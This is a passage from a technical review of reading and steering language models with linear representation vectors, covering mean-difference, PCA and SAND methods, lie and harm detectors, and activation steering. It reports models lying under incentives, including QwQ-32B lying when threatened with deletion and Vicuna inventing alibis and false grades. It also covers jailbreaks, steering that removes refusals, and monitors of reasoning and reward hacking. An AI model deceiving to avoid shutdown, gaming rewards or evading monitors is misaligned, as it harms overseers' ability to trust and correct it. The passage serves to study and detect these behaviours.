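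*E ‖h₊ − h₋ − v‖²*

where h₊ and h₋ are the hidden states of a pair and E means the average over pairs. Their theorem is that the minimum occurs at v = E(h₊ − h₋), the mean difference, for any distribution of pairs in which the hidden states have finite means.

The proof takes a few lines. Write d for h₊ − h₋ and μ for its average, and split the error into d − v = (d − μ) + (μ − v). When squared and averaged, the cross-term vanishes because d − μ averages to zero, which leaves

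*E ‖d − v‖² = E ‖d − μ‖² + ‖μ − v‖²*

The first term doesn't depend on v, and the second is zero only when v = μ. Im and Li reach the same result by setting the gradient, 2v − 2μ, to zero and noting that the function is convex.

PCA with balanced signs finds the line that best fits the differences. It minimises the average of ‖dᵢ − cᵢv‖², where each pair has its own multiplier cᵢ, which may be negative. In the example with (3, 4) and (3, −4), PCA picks the second axis, which leaves a squared error of 9 per pair because multipliers of 4 and −4 match the second coordinate exactly. The first axis leaves 16. The mean difference is the single shift that best fits all the pairs. Steering with a fixed vector also applies a single shift, so the mean difference suits it better when labels are available.

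The two directions are close when the average is large compared with the spread, since μμᵀ then dominates the covariance. *"Average" Approximates "First Principal Component"?* (2021) reports that the average of a language model's representations points in almost the same direction as their first principal component. But representations often share a large common part, and subtracting one member of a matched pair from the other removes most of it, so the result may not hold for the differences.

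The theorem also uses "optimal" only in terms of distances between hidden states at one layer, and it doesn't cover what the later layers do with the change. Im and Li point out that a vector with the smallest average error can still be a poor choice for individual inputs.

### Im and Li's experiments

Im and Li tested the theorem on Llama-2-7B-Chat, using seven behaviours from published sets of two-option questions. Each contrastive pair contained the same question twice, followed once by the letter of the answer that showed the behaviour and once by the letter of the other answer. They computed all vectors at layer 13 and used separate validation questions to choose a multiplier for each vector. The table gives the percentage of test questions on which the model chose the answer that showed the behaviour, with the vector added and with it subtracted. An effective vector produces a high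 percentage when added and a low one when subtracted.

| Behaviour | Mean difference, added | Mean difference, subtracted | PCA, added | PCA, subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 74 | 10 | 48 | 18 |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 90 | 16 | 68 | 48 |
| One-boxing in Newcomb's problem | 64 | 24 | 48 | 40 |
| Refusal | 90 | 20 | 64 | 64 |
| Awareness of being an AI | 80 | 12 | 32 | 36 |
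| Survival instinct | 64 | 18 | 58 | 30 |
| Wealth-seeking | 62 | 28 | 56 | 48 |

The mean difference performs best in every case, often by a wide margin. For refusal, the PCA vector gives 64% whether the researchers add or subtract it, and for awareness of being an AI, it has a slight effect in the wrong direction.

But this is probably not a test of LAT as Zou and colleagues specified it. Im and Li's formula applies PCA to h₊ − h₋ without alternating the signs. They also remark that when all the differences are identical, the first component is "not defined", since there is no variance. That is true of centred PCA when the differences all point the same way, but if half of them were reversed, PCA would recover the shared shift exactly. Im and Li promise a code release but give no link, so the formula and this remark are the best evidence of what they ran. Both indicate that PCA subtracted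 the concept when it centred the differences. Their corrigibility plot fits this too, since the positive and negative hidden states differ along a direction almost perpendicular to the PCA vector, as in the first worked example.

The vectors also had different lengths. Im and Li scaled the PCA vector to length 1 but left the mean difference at its natural length, then tried the same multipliers, from 0.5 to 3, on both. If the natural length is well above 1, the PCA vector changed the hidden states much less at each multiplier. Length matters in their data. For corrigibility, a classifier trained to separate the positive and negative hidden states produced a vector that had nearly the same direction as the mean difference but was much shorter, and it reached 82%, compared with 90% for the mean difference. Im and Li attribute the shortfall to the vector's length.

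The answer letters might have caused problems even with correct signs. If A marks the behaviour in about half of the questions, the difference between "A" and "B" is added in about half of the pairs and subtracted in the rest, as with the second coordinate in (3, 4) and (3, −4). If the letters shift the hidden state more than the behaviour does, LAT will return a vector for A against B even with balanced signs. A rerun with alternating signs, unit-length differences and steering vectors of equal length would show how much each cause contributes to the gap. The current experiment is strong evidence against running centred PCA on positive-minus-negative differences, but weak evidence about LAT.

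The mean difference minimises squared error, but it is not always the most effective vector for steering. In one test, the researchers removed the answer options and had GPT-4 rate the model's free-form replies from 0 to 10, then compared the average ratings with the vector added and with it subtracted. The mean difference produced the largest gap for four behaviours, but the classifier's vector did better for the other three. For corrigibility, one of those three, the gap was 7.58 points with the classifier's vector and 2.28 with the mean difference.

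On questions where the unsteered model already favoured the behaviour, adding the mean difference lowered the probability of the matching answer for all seven behaviours, by 44 points for corrigibility and 53 for survival instinct. The theorem may explain why. The vector minimises the error for negative examples, so moving a positive example by the same amount can overshoot.

Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), who built the steering toolkit EasySteer, got a much better result with PCA. They steered two models on TruthfulQA with vectors computed from truthful and untruthful answers. In Llama 3.1 8B, multiple-choice accuracy rose from 50.6% without steering to 56.8% with the mean difference and 62.7% with PCA. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, it rose from 55.1% to 60.1% with the mean difference and 59.2% with PCA. PCA can match or beat the mean difference for steering, at least on one benchmark.

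### SAND, a replacement for PCA

Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, keep the rest of LAT and replace only the PCA step. Their method is called SAND, for Sum of Activation-based Normalized Differences. It subtracts the negative hidden state from the positive one in each pair, scales the difference to length 1, and adds up the results:

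*v ∝ Σ dᵢ / ‖dᵢ‖*

They derive the sum from a statistical model. Vectors of length 1 are points on the surface of a sphere, and Nguyen and Leng assume that the scaled differences cluster around the true concept direction u according to a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which is roughly a bell curve on a sphere. The density at a point x is

*f(x) = c(κ) exp(κ u·x)*

where κ measures how tightly the points cluster and c(κ) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. Maximum likelihood estimation picks the u under which the observed differences are most probable. The logarithm of their joint probability is

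*n log c(κ) + κ u·(x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)*

Only the dot product depends on u, and for a vector of length 1 it is largest when u points along the sum.

SAND does no centring, so it can't subtract the concept. For the pairs (3, 4) and (3, −4), the unrelated parts cancel and the sum lies on the first axis. Like the mean difference, SAND needs a label for every pair.

SAND differs from the mean difference only in its scaling, and the two give the same direction if all differences have the same length. In the earlier example, where six pairs differ by (1, 0) and two by (0, 3), the mean difference is 45 degrees from the concept direction, SAND is 18 degrees from it, and PCA with scaling and balanced signs matches it exactly. PCA can therefore be better when a minority of pairs share an unrelated feature. SAND and the mean difference are better when an unrelated feature is large but points both ways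 equally often.

On real data, Nguyen and Leng found that the SAND and mean-difference vectors were much more similar to each other than either was to the PCA vector, especially from the middle layers onwards. This held with as few as six examples. They also tried a second version that measures lengths after a transformation based on the model's vocabulary vectors, which gave very similar directions.

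For TruthfulQA, Nguyen and Leng used the same six sample questions as Zou and colleagues and ran 15 trials with LLaMA-2-Chat. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The PCA column shows Zou and colleagues' results, which Nguyen and Leng checked by rerunning the experiments.

| Model | LAT with PCA | LAT with SAND |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 58.2 | 59.7 |
| 13B | 54.2 | 56.2 |
| 70B | 69.8 | 71.1 |
| Average | 60.7 | 62.3 |

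In each trial, they shuffled the order of the two answers, following Zou and colleagues. This slightly changed the PCA vectors, as expected from the mmᵀ term with only six pairs, but did not affect SAND. The shuffling also supports reading LAT as a method with balanced signs, which makes this comparison fairer than Im and Li's. The advantage over PCA shrinks to between 1.3 and 2 points.

Gains on other question-answering benchmarks were mostly small as well. With LLaMA-2 base models, the average rose from 68.7% to 69.0% on CommonsenseQA and from 65.7% to 66.7% on ARC-Challenge. On OpenBookQA, however, the average rose by 5 points, and the 70B model's score rose from 62.5% to 71.5%.

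Nguyen and Leng also compared the vectors for steering, adding directions for "male to female" and "lowercase to uppercase" at the last layer of LLaMA-2 7B. They used 15 texts after which the model's most likely next word was "king". SAND shifted probability towards "queen" and "King" respectively, whereas PCA shifted it the opposite way in both cases. A PCA vector with the wrong sign would have this effect, and LAT's labelling step exists to correct the sign, so these two cases are weak evidence about the axis that PCA found. A third test, using the direction for "French to Spanish", is more informative because this direction should have left both the gender and the case comparisons unchanged. SAND barely changed them, while PCA moved the output towards uppercase.

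Nguyen and Leng point out that the mean difference had already done well in Zou and colleagues' own study of utility, ranking first in two tests of causal influence and in the top two for prediction. That study also included k-means, which splits unlabelled hidden states into two clusters and subtracts one cluster's centre from the other's. Like PCA, k-means needs labels only to set the vector's sign.

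The choice of method depends mainly on whether the pairs are labeled. If the positive member of every pair is known, as it is when the researcher writes the two opposing prompts, the mean difference is the sensible default, and SAND is a low-compute alternative when some differences are much longer than others. PCA with balanced signs is useful when the order of the pairs is unknown, or as a check on the mean difference. If the two directions differ sharply, something other than the concept is causing most of the variation, and the stimuli need to be reviewed.

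### What current toolkits compute

Most people who steer models use a software package, and different packages use the name PCA for different procedures. *SteeringSafety*, a framework for measuring the side effects of steering, even lists PCA and LAT as separate methods. The table compares several versions for the case where the user always supplies the positive example first.

| Version | Input to PCA | Is the average subtracted? | Does a constant concept shift survive? |
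|---|---|---|---|
| LAT formula for functions | Differences with alternating signs | Yes, but it is near zero | Yes |
| EasySteer, "Center PCA" | Both members of each pair, minus their midpoint | Yes, but it is exactly zero | Yes |
| EasySteer, "Diff PCA" | Plain differences | The formula doesn't specify | Only without centring |
| Dialz formula | Plain differences | No | Yes |
| repeng, "pca_diff" | Plain differences | Yes | No |

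Center PCA subtracts the midpoint of each pair's two hidden states from both of them, leaving half the difference for the positive example and minus half for the negative one. Every difference therefore enters the PCA in both directions, and the average is exactly zero. To choose the vector's sign, Xu and colleagues compare the average scores of the positive and negative examples and reverse the vector if the negative ones score higher.

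*Dialz* (Siddique, Turner and Espinosa-Anke, 2025) presents a Python library that uses PCA by default and offers the mean difference as an option. The paper defines the reading vector as the unit vector w that maximises ‖Xw‖², where each row of X is one plain difference. This formula doesn't subtract the average, so it gives the same axis as PCA with perfectly balanced signs. The standard PCA routine in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, subtracts the average automatically, so a program that passes plain differences to it doesn't compute this formula.

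*Two bugs in repeng*, by a developer writing as bamdad, reports this fault in repeng, another steering library. Siddique and colleagues describe repeng as based on Zou and colleagues' code. In bamdad's example, the positive prompt is always "Tell me about oceans" and the negative prompts mention various other things. The average difference is the hidden state for oceans minus the average for the negative prompts, which is the concept the user wants. The "pca_diff" option subtracts this average difference and returns a direction that reflects how the negative prompts differ among themselves.

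The PCA routine in the panda-guard file also subtracts the average, but the file contains no code for forming, scaling or reversing differences. Whether the concept remains after the subtraction therefore depends on the program that calls the routine.

A simple test is to pass the differences (3, 2), (3, −2), (3, 1) and (3, −1) to a toolkit's PCA function. If it returns the second axis, it has subtracted the mean difference and removed the concept. The user can fix this by adding a reversed copy of every difference. If a toolkit accepts only texts, swapping the positive and negative examples in a random half of the pairs has nearly the same effect. The toolkit will then have the wrong labels for those pairs, so the user has to use the original labels to set the sign at each layer.

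## Reading the model with the vector

A reading vector turns each hidden state into a score. A working detector also needs rules for choosing the layer, combining scores across tokens, and setting a threshold for detection. The 2023 work on LAT gives little guidance on thresholds, because most of its tests only involve picking the highest-scoring of several texts.

### From a score to a detector

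To score a new text, the researcher places it in a template, runs the model and takes the hidden state h at the chosen token and layer. Zou and colleagues then normalise h with the parameters saved from fitting the PCA, and take the dot product with v. If normalising means subtracting a stored average m, this gives

*score = (h − m) · v*

With the direction v = (0.8, 0.6) from earlier, the states (3, 1) and (−1, 2) score 3.0 and 0.4. Their average, (1, 1.5), scores 1.7. Subtracting this average from each state changes the scores to 1.3 and −1.3, with zero between them. Every score drops by the same amount, so the subtraction can't change which of two texts scores higher.

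LAT runs PCA on differences between hidden states, and the average of these differences is close to zero when the signs are balanced. If the procedure is read literally, subtracting that average barely changes the scores, and true and false texts may both score far above zero. Subtracting the average hidden state instead would make zero a meaningful reference point.

A multiple-choice question doesn't need a threshold, since one can score each answer and pick the highest. Ribeiro and colleagues, who applied LAT to computer code, point out that their score only allows comparisons between candidate programs and doesn't by itself classify a program as correct. To flag a single text, one needs a threshold and labelled examples to set it. The threshold can go halfway between the average scores of true and false examples. For monitoring, it is usually better to run the detector on many harmless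 texts and set the threshold so that it flags only a small share of them.

When deception is rare, even a detector with a low false positive rate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one response in 1,000 is deceptive, and a detector flags 90% of deceptive responses and 1% of honest ones. Among 100,000 responses, it would flag 90 of the 100 deceptive ones and 999 honest ones, so only about one in twelve flagged responses would be deceptive.

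Researchers usually choose the layer by its accuracy on labelled validation examples, such as the 25 pairs that Zou and colleagues used for probability and risk. Choosing it by its accuracy on the test questions would inflate the result. In the earlier example of LLaMA-2-Chat 13B with the six sample questions, it would add 10 points. The useful layers also differ between versions of a model. In LLaMA-2 7B, the chat version represented truthfulness clearly in almost all the middle and late layers, while accuracy in the base version often fell in the later ones.

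For a behaviour such as lying, the detector needs a score at every token. Zou and colleagues add up the honesty scores from several layers and reverse the sign:

*lie score at token t = − Σ v_ℓ · h_ℓ,t*

where the sum runs over the chosen layers ℓ. They used the middle 20 layers, which gave the best readings. Adding layers together evens out errors specific to one of them, although layers with longer hidden states count for more unless one standardises the scores first.

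Judging a whole reply also requires combining its tokens' scores, for example by taking their average or maximum. If a threshold flagged 1% of honest tokens and these errors were independent, 87% of honest 200-token replies would contain at least one flagged token. Errors on neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the real figure would be lower, but a threshold that works for tokens can still be far too sensitive for replies.

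### Question answering in 2023

The best-known test of LAT as a detector used the version of TruthfulQA where each question has several answers and only one is true. Standard scoring picks the answer to which the model gives the highest log-probability. For LAT, Zou and colleagues placed each answer in the truthfulness template and picked the one with the highest LAT score. They also tried prompting the model to rate each answer's truthfulness with one of seven phrases. Each phrase has a value from −1 to 1, and the rating is the average of these values, weighted by the model's probability for each phrase.

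The table shows accuracy in per cent for LLaMA-2-Chat, with LAT averaged over 15 trials for each of the three stimulus sets described earlier.

| Method | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard scoring | 31.0 | 35.9 | 29.9 |
| Prompted rating | 32.2 | 50.3 | 59.2 |
| LAT, science questions | 55.0 | 49.6 | 65.9 |
| LAT, self-generated examples | 58.9 | 53.1 | 69.8 |
| LAT, six sample questions | 58.2 | 54.2 | 69.8 |

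With its best stimuli, LAT beats standard scoring by 18 to 40 points. The prompted rating is a fairer comparison because, like LAT, it uses a prompt about truthfulness. LAT beats the rating by 27 points in the 7B model, 4 in the 13B model and 11 in the 70B model. With the science questions as stimuli instead, LAT does slightly worse than the rating in the 13B model.

The rating did even better on the utility task, where the model picks the happier of two scenarios. It scored 80.3% in the 7B model and 83.9% in the 70B model, compared with 79.2% and 79.4% for LAT at the last token. Zou and colleagues also report that a user's wrong guess reduces LAT's accuracy less than the rating's. On TruthfulQA, this holds when LAT is read at the best concept token but not at the default last token, where LAT lost 30% of its accuracy in the 7B model and the rating lost 15%. In the 13B model, LAT fell to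 37.8%, below the rating's 39.5%.

The researchers then compared LAT with few-shot prompting, which puts worked examples into the prompt before the question. They used LLaMA-2 base models and gave LAT no more examples than the prompt contained. Averaged over the three model sizes, LAT scored higher on all five question-answering benchmarks, by between 0.8 points on CommonsenseQA and 10.8 on OpenBookQA and RACE, a reading-comprehension test. But few-shot prompting beat LAT on CommonsenseQA in the 70B model, by 78.5% to 75.1%, and was marginally ahead on RACE in the 7B model. LAT's largest gain in a single model was on RACE, where the 70B model scored 72.1% with LAT and 52.4% with few-shot prompting.

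LAT also scored higher than its closest predecessor, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS). On six language-understanding tasks with DeBERTa, an older model that classifies text instead of generating it, LAT averaged 82% and CCS 69%. The margin ranged from 2 points on QNLI, which tests whether a sentence answers a question, to 29 points on COPA, which tests reasoning about causes and effects. But Zou and colleagues took the CCS figures from the original CCS paper and wrote LAT templates for each task, so the templates may have contributed as much to LAT's lead as the method did.

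For other concepts, LAT's accuracy was 72.5% for power, 81.0% for utility, 85.0% for morality, 90.7% for risk and 92.6% for probability.

### From a correct reading to an accusation of lying

Zou and colleagues draw a strong conclusion from the gap between LAT and standard scoring on TruthfulQA. They define a truthful model as one that avoids asserting falsehoods, and an honest model as one that asserts what it believes. A model that gives a wrong answer it believes is therefore untruthful but honest. Since LAT often finds the true answer where standard scoring doesn't, and vectors from three sources of stimuli perform similarly, they infer that the models have a consistent internal concept of truth. They attribute the low standard scores largely to cases in which the model "knowingly provides answers that deviate from its internal concept of truthfulness". They add that larger models may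 be less honest, because standard accuracy is lower for the 70B model than for the 13B, while the prompted rating improves with size.

The claim that the model has an internal concept of truth has reasonable support. A vector computed from school science questions can be used to identify true answers to TruthfulQA's questions about popular misconceptions, so it can't just reflect the style of TruthfulQA. At the least, the hidden states contain information about truth that ranking answers by probability doesn't use.

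The conclusion that the model is dishonest has much weaker support, because the model doesn't assert anything in standard scoring. The researcher supplies the answers and measures the probability the model assigns to each one as text. A popular myth can rank above its correction simply because people write it more often, or because it is shorter and the score is a sum of log-probabilities.

The prompted ratings further weaken the accusation that the models conceal their beliefs, since a model that did so would presumably conceal them in its ratings too. In the 70B model, the gap between standard scoring and the best LAT result is 39.9 points, and just asking the model to rate truthfulness closes 29.3 of them. In the 13B model, asking closes 14.4 of 18.3 points. Only the 7B result fits the accusation, since asking closes 1.2 of 27.9 points, but a small model may also just be bad at using a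 seven-point verbal scale.

It is also unclear whether a model that gives a false answer knows at the time that it is false. LAT's template asks about truthfulness, and LAT reads the hidden state just before the model replies, so a high score may mean only that the model can judge an answer when asked to. A student who repeats a myth in an essay, and recognizes it as false only when the teacher asks "is that really true?", has been careless rather than dishonest. Evidence of dishonesty would have to come from hidden states recorded while the model gives the false answer, without the question about truthfulness.

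TruthfulQA is also an imperfect test of belief because its questions invite myths. The true answer will often deny something or hedge, so a vector for caution could score well without tracking truth. The vector from science questions partly addresses this problem, since those questions don't invite myths. Even at 69.8% accuracy, LAT fails on about three questions in ten, and for any one of them we can't tell from the score whether the model lacked the knowledge or the vector failed to find it.

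Zou and colleagues say that reading can establish only a correlation, and that showing a causal effect requires changing the hidden states. A causal effect still would not show intent, because a direction could raise the probability of true answers even if the model had never chosen to give false ones.

### The lie detector and its false alarms

The honesty vector comes closer to a test of dishonesty because it is applied to the hidden states of the reply itself. On held-out examples, it distinguished replies given under an instruction to be honest from those given under an instruction to be dishonest with over 90% accuracy. However, the stimuli were true statements in both cases, so the result shows that the vector can be used to identify which instruction the model received, not whether the model lied.

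Zou and colleagues therefore also tried scenarios that gave the model an incentive to lie but no instruction to do so. They asked Vicuna-33B-Uncensored, a chat model without the usual safety training, what it would tell a teacher after copying a friend's homework and what it would tell the police after killing someone. It admitted the copying but invented a story of self-defence for the killing. The dishonesty scores over the first 40 tokens were visibly higher for the second reply. This is encouraging, but it is one pair of replies, and they differ in topic as well as honesty. A vector that responded to violence or to the police would have produced similar scores.

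In a longer example, a student who got a D− has thrown away the teacher's gradebook, and the teacher asks everyone to report their own grades. The model first said it would admit to the D−. When the user added that the model needed to avoid a bad grade, it claimed a B+, and the lie scores rose.

The model's first answer, "D", was true, but the model came close to giving a false one. At the token for the grade, it gave D a probability of 39.8%, C 37.3%, B 11.6% and A 11.3%. It wrote "D" because the researchers had it pick the most probable token. If they had sampled from these probabilities instead, it would have named a false grade about 60% of the time. An internal detector could in principle notice such a tendency even when the text looks honest, which is the strongest argument for having one.

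The detector also fired when the model was only discussing lies. One example was "say that I did better", from a sentence that called lying tempting but honesty important. Another was the remark that a B+ is not "too high that it would raise suspicion". Zou and colleagues interpret these detections as neural activity associated with lying. For someone using the detector, the first is a false alarm, and such false alarms would be frequent in any conversation about honesty.

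Their immorality detector had the same problem. It responded when Vicuna considered threatening children with a gun, as intended, but also when harmless replies contained the words "use the gun". They suggest that the phrase may be strongly associated with immoral behaviour, in which case the detector may not reliably track intent. These examples, like the fiction and correct code that set off J. Levy's version of the lie detector, suggest that the vectors respond partly to subject matter. Zou and colleagues left a comprehensive evaluation of lie detection to future research.

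### Picking out correct code

Correctness is easier to test cleanly with programs than with answers about misconceptions, because one can run a program. In the December 2025 version of this test, Ribeiro and colleagues counted a program as correct if it passed the benchmark's tests. They gave four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters tasks that each had one correct and three incorrect programs. They compared LAT with picking the program to which the model assigned the highest probability per token, and with asking the model how confident it was, either on a seven-point scale or with "True" or "False". They fitted the vector on a tenth of the tasks, chose the layer on another tenth and tested on the rest.

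The table gives accuracy in per cent on BigCodeBench, a benchmark of practical programming tasks, using the better of the two confidence questions. Picking at random scored 27.5%.

| Model | Probability | Stated confidence | LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 5.7 | 28.9 | 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 5.0 | 41.1 | 54.4 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 4.8 | 24.7 | 50.3 |
| OpenCoder 8B | 6.4 | 27.3 | 56.3 |

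LAT clearly beat both alternatives here. It also beat them on HumanEval, an easier benchmark, with accuracies between 41.4% and 60.7%. Vectors fitted on other programming data mostly did worse, sometimes worse than guessing.

The scores of around 5% for probability are far below the roughly 25% expected from random guessing. This is probably because language models assign higher probability to code written by other language models. The correct program was always the benchmark's reference solution, while the incorrect ones were failed attempts by Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The pairs used to fit the vector had the same difference in source, so LAT could have scored well by separating reference solutions from model-written code.

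A second experiment is relevant here because all the candidate programs for a task came from the same model. Each model wrote ten programs per task, and LAT picked one. The table gives the percentage of BigCodeBench tasks on which the chosen program passed. The synthetic vector comes from tasks where a single model wrote both the correct and the incorrect program.

| Model | Random pick | LAT, fitted on BigCodeBench | LAT, fitted on synthetic tasks |
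|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 3.5 | 1.4 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 5.7 | 4.9 | 5.2 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 1.6 | 0.8 | 2.7 |
| OpenCoder 8B | 7.6 | 6.8 | 8.4 |

The vector that did well in the first experiment is now worse than a random pick in all four models, while the synthetic vector beats a random pick in three. One would expect this if the first vector had partly learned authorship. The evidence is only suggestive, because the differences amount to a handful of the 367 tasks and few of the ranking comparisons reached statistical significance. On HumanEval, the vector fitted on that benchmark raised Qwen from 64.5% to 85.1% but lowered OpenCoder from 76.9% to 63.6%.

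Using LAT to choose from ten programs didn't always beat writing just one. With a setting that made its output less random, Qwen solved 85.1% of the HumanEval tasks in a single attempt, the same share as LAT achieved by choosing from ten. On BigCodeBench, OpenCoder's single attempt passed 11.4% of the time, against 8.4% for the best LAT choice.

LAT's main practical advantage in this study is its short preparation time. Fitting the vector and choosing the layer took 3.75 seconds on average, whereas preparing RankEF, a ranking model trained on the results of running code, took 172 hours of computing time. Ribeiro and colleagues leave open whether the vector reflects an understanding of what the code does or surface patterns that tend to accompany correct code.

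### Deception in a reasoning model

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, which can provide evidence of knowledge that TruthfulQA does not. Wang, Zhang and Sun (2025), in *When Thinking LLMs Lie*, count a falsehood as strategic deception only if the chain of thought contains an acknowledgement of the truth and a decision to depart from it to reach a goal. They studied QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model with 64 layers, using simple true and false statements about topics such as cities, animals and companies.

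To make the model lie, they added a threat to the prompt, which said that it would be deleted if it revealed the truth and would stay operational if it lied. It then gave false answers at least 60% of the time on every topic. Wang and colleagues computed one LAT vector per layer from 400 stimuli, subtracting the hidden states for a neutral prompt from those for the threatening one. Their detector takes the cosine similarity between a new hidden state and the vector, which is the dot product after scaling both to length 1, and converts it to a number between 0 and 1:

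*p = (cosine similarity + 1) / 2*

Linear Artificial Tomography treats p as a probability, but p isn't calibrated. A cosine similarity of 0.2 always gives p = 0.6, regardless of how often hidden states with that similarity precede a lie.

Wang and colleagues report 89% detection accuracy. The most stable results came from layers 39 to 50. At some layers, accuracy was perfect for the statements about animals and general facts. Results were worst for the statements about companies, the topic on which the model's knowledge was weakest.

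This probably does not measure lie detection. The hidden states come from the last token of the prompt, before the model has started to reason or answer. The test combined threatening prompts with prompts that said the model could choose to lie or be honest, and in the steering experiment's baseline the model never lied under the second kind. A detector that only recognised the threat would therefore do well. If the labels recorded actual lies, such a detector would also do worst on companies, because the threatened model lied less often on topics it knew less about, and each true answer under threat would count as a false alarm.

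The vector may still capture an intention to lie that forms while the model reads the prompt. Comparing threatening prompts that led to a lie with threatening prompts that led to a true answer could test this, because the wording would be the same in both groups and only the behaviour would differ.

### Internal monitors in 2026

Later tests suggest that looking for a single direction for deception is part of the problem. Natarajan and colleagues found that the best single detector for all kinds of deception improved AUROC by only 0.032, whereas choosing the best detector for each kind improved it by 0.108. The 0.108 is an upper limit because they chose the detectors after seeing the results, but experiments with synthetic data suggest that it can be reached if one knows in advance which kind to expect. They recommend that organisations decide which kinds of deception worry them and build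 a detector for each.

Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes detectors with a similarly narrow target: reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the grading instead of doing the task. The company, which sells tools for inspecting models, reports that a clear internal signal accompanies reward hacking and that its probes detect the hacking in real time.

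Demand for such monitors has grown because a model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what it is doing. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He adds that OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

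Anthropic's newer tools work differently from LAT, which returns one number for a concept the researcher chose beforehand. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains one model to describe a hidden state in words and another to reconstruct the hidden state from the description, so the researcher doesn't have to choose a concept first. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but its output didn't mention this. A description can still be wrong, because training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward faithful explanations.

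The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls the efficacy and limits of many monitoring techniques "poorly understood". Lindsey writes that the concern about written reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors of internal activations.

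## Steering by changing the activations

Steering uses a vector to change hidden states instead of measuring them. While the model runs, a short piece of code alters a chosen layer's hidden states before they reach the next layer. Each later layer adds an update to the altered states, so the change usually lasts until the model predicts the next token. The weights stay the same, and removing the code restores the original model.

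### Three operations

Zou and colleagues use three operations, counting addition and subtraction as one. The table shows each one applied to two hidden states, with v = (1, 0) and c = 0.5. R is the original hidden state, R′ is the new one, and c sets the strength of the operation.

| Operation | Formula | Result for (2, 1) | Result for (−2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | R′ = R + cv | (2.5, 1) | (−1.5, 1) |
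| Subtraction | R′ = R − cv | (1.5, 1) | (−2.5, 1) |
| Conditional | R′ = R + sign(R·v)cv | (2.5, 1) | (−2.5, 1) |
| Projection | R′ = R − (R·v / ‖v‖²)v | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

Adding or subtracting a concept's vector is useful when the researcher wants more or less of the concept regardless of the input. For example, a model correctly named Mount Everest as the highest mountain, but said it was in the United States after the researchers subtracted the honesty vector. When they told a model to lie and added the vector, it answered truthfully. The table shows some measured effects on 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 models.

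| Change | What the researchers measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add happiness | Harmful requests the model complied with | 0% | 100% |
| Add sadness | Harmful requests the model complied with | 0% | 0% |
| Subtract racial bias | Invented sarcoidosis patients who were Black women | 60% | 13% |
| Subtract memorisation | Famous quotations completed word for word | 89.3% | 37.9% |

For memorisation, the researchers also tried a vector with its components randomly shuffled, which left at least 85% of the quotations intact. The large drop therefore came from the vector's direction and not just from disturbing the model. The happiness vector was meant to make the model more cheerful, but the steered model no longer refused anything. A vector can therefore change much more than the concept it is named after.

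The conditional operation checks whether a hidden state's score is positive or negative and pushes the state further in that direction. This amplifies a distinction the model already makes. Reversing v has no effect because the minus sign appears twice and cancels, so the researcher doesn't need labels to decide which way v should point.

However, the operation works as intended only if zero separates the two groups' scores, and raw scores may all be on the same side of zero. If harmless requests scored about 1 and harmful ones about 3, the formula would push both groups up, as plain addition does. Subtracting the midpoint, 2, from each score before taking the sign would fix this.

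Projection removes the hidden state's entire component along v. It has no coefficient, and the length of v doesn't matter because the formula divides by its square. Hidden states that differed only along v become identical, which makes projection useful for testing whether the model needs that information. It is less suitable for making a model neutral about something, because a score of zero may itself be unusual. If ordinary text scores around 3, for example, later layers may respond to a score of zero in unexpected ways.

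### Amplifying the model's own judgement of harm

Zou and colleagues used the conditional form to help Vicuna-13B, a chat model, refuse harmful requests. They computed a harmfulness vector from 64 harmful and 64 harmless instructions. The vector distinguished new harmful instructions from harmless ones with over 90% accuracy, even when they contained jailbreaks (additions to a prompt that get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse). So the model's hidden states still represented the harm in requests that the model went on to fulfil.

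Adding the harmfulness vector to every request should produce more refusals, but it also makes harmless requests look harmful. The conditional form should avoid this by pushing the two kinds of request apart. The researchers compared the two operations on 500 new instructions, half of them harmful. The manual jailbreak told the model how to begin its reply, and the automatic one appended a nonsense string found by a search algorithm. Each cell gives the percentage of harmless instructions the model followed, then the percentage of harmful ones it refused.

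| Control | No jailbreak | Manual jailbreak | Automatic jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 / 99 | 98 / 65 | 98 / 16 |
| Plain addition | 86 / 99 | 95 / 78 | 92 / 81 |
| Conditional | 88 / 99 | 96 / 84 | 92 / 83 |

Under the automatic jailbreak, both operations raise refusals from 16% to over 80%. The conditional form is never worse than plain addition, but its advantage is small. With 250 instructions of each kind, a 2-point difference is only five instructions, and only the 6-point difference under the manual jailbreak is much larger. The conditional form still makes the model less helpful when there is no jailbreak, lowering the share of harmless instructions it follows from 94% to 88% with no benefit in return.

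Newer methods replace zero with a measured threshold and leave acceptable hidden states alone. *Activation capping*, from *The Assistant Axis* (2026), uses a direction associated with a chat model's default assistant persona. If a hidden state's score is below a minimum τ, the method raises it to τ:

*R′ = R + (τ − R·v)v if R·v < τ, and R′ = R otherwise*

Here v has length 1. The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of the scores in a large sample of replies, some from the default assistant and some from the model playing other characters. They had to cap several layers at once to get a useful effect.

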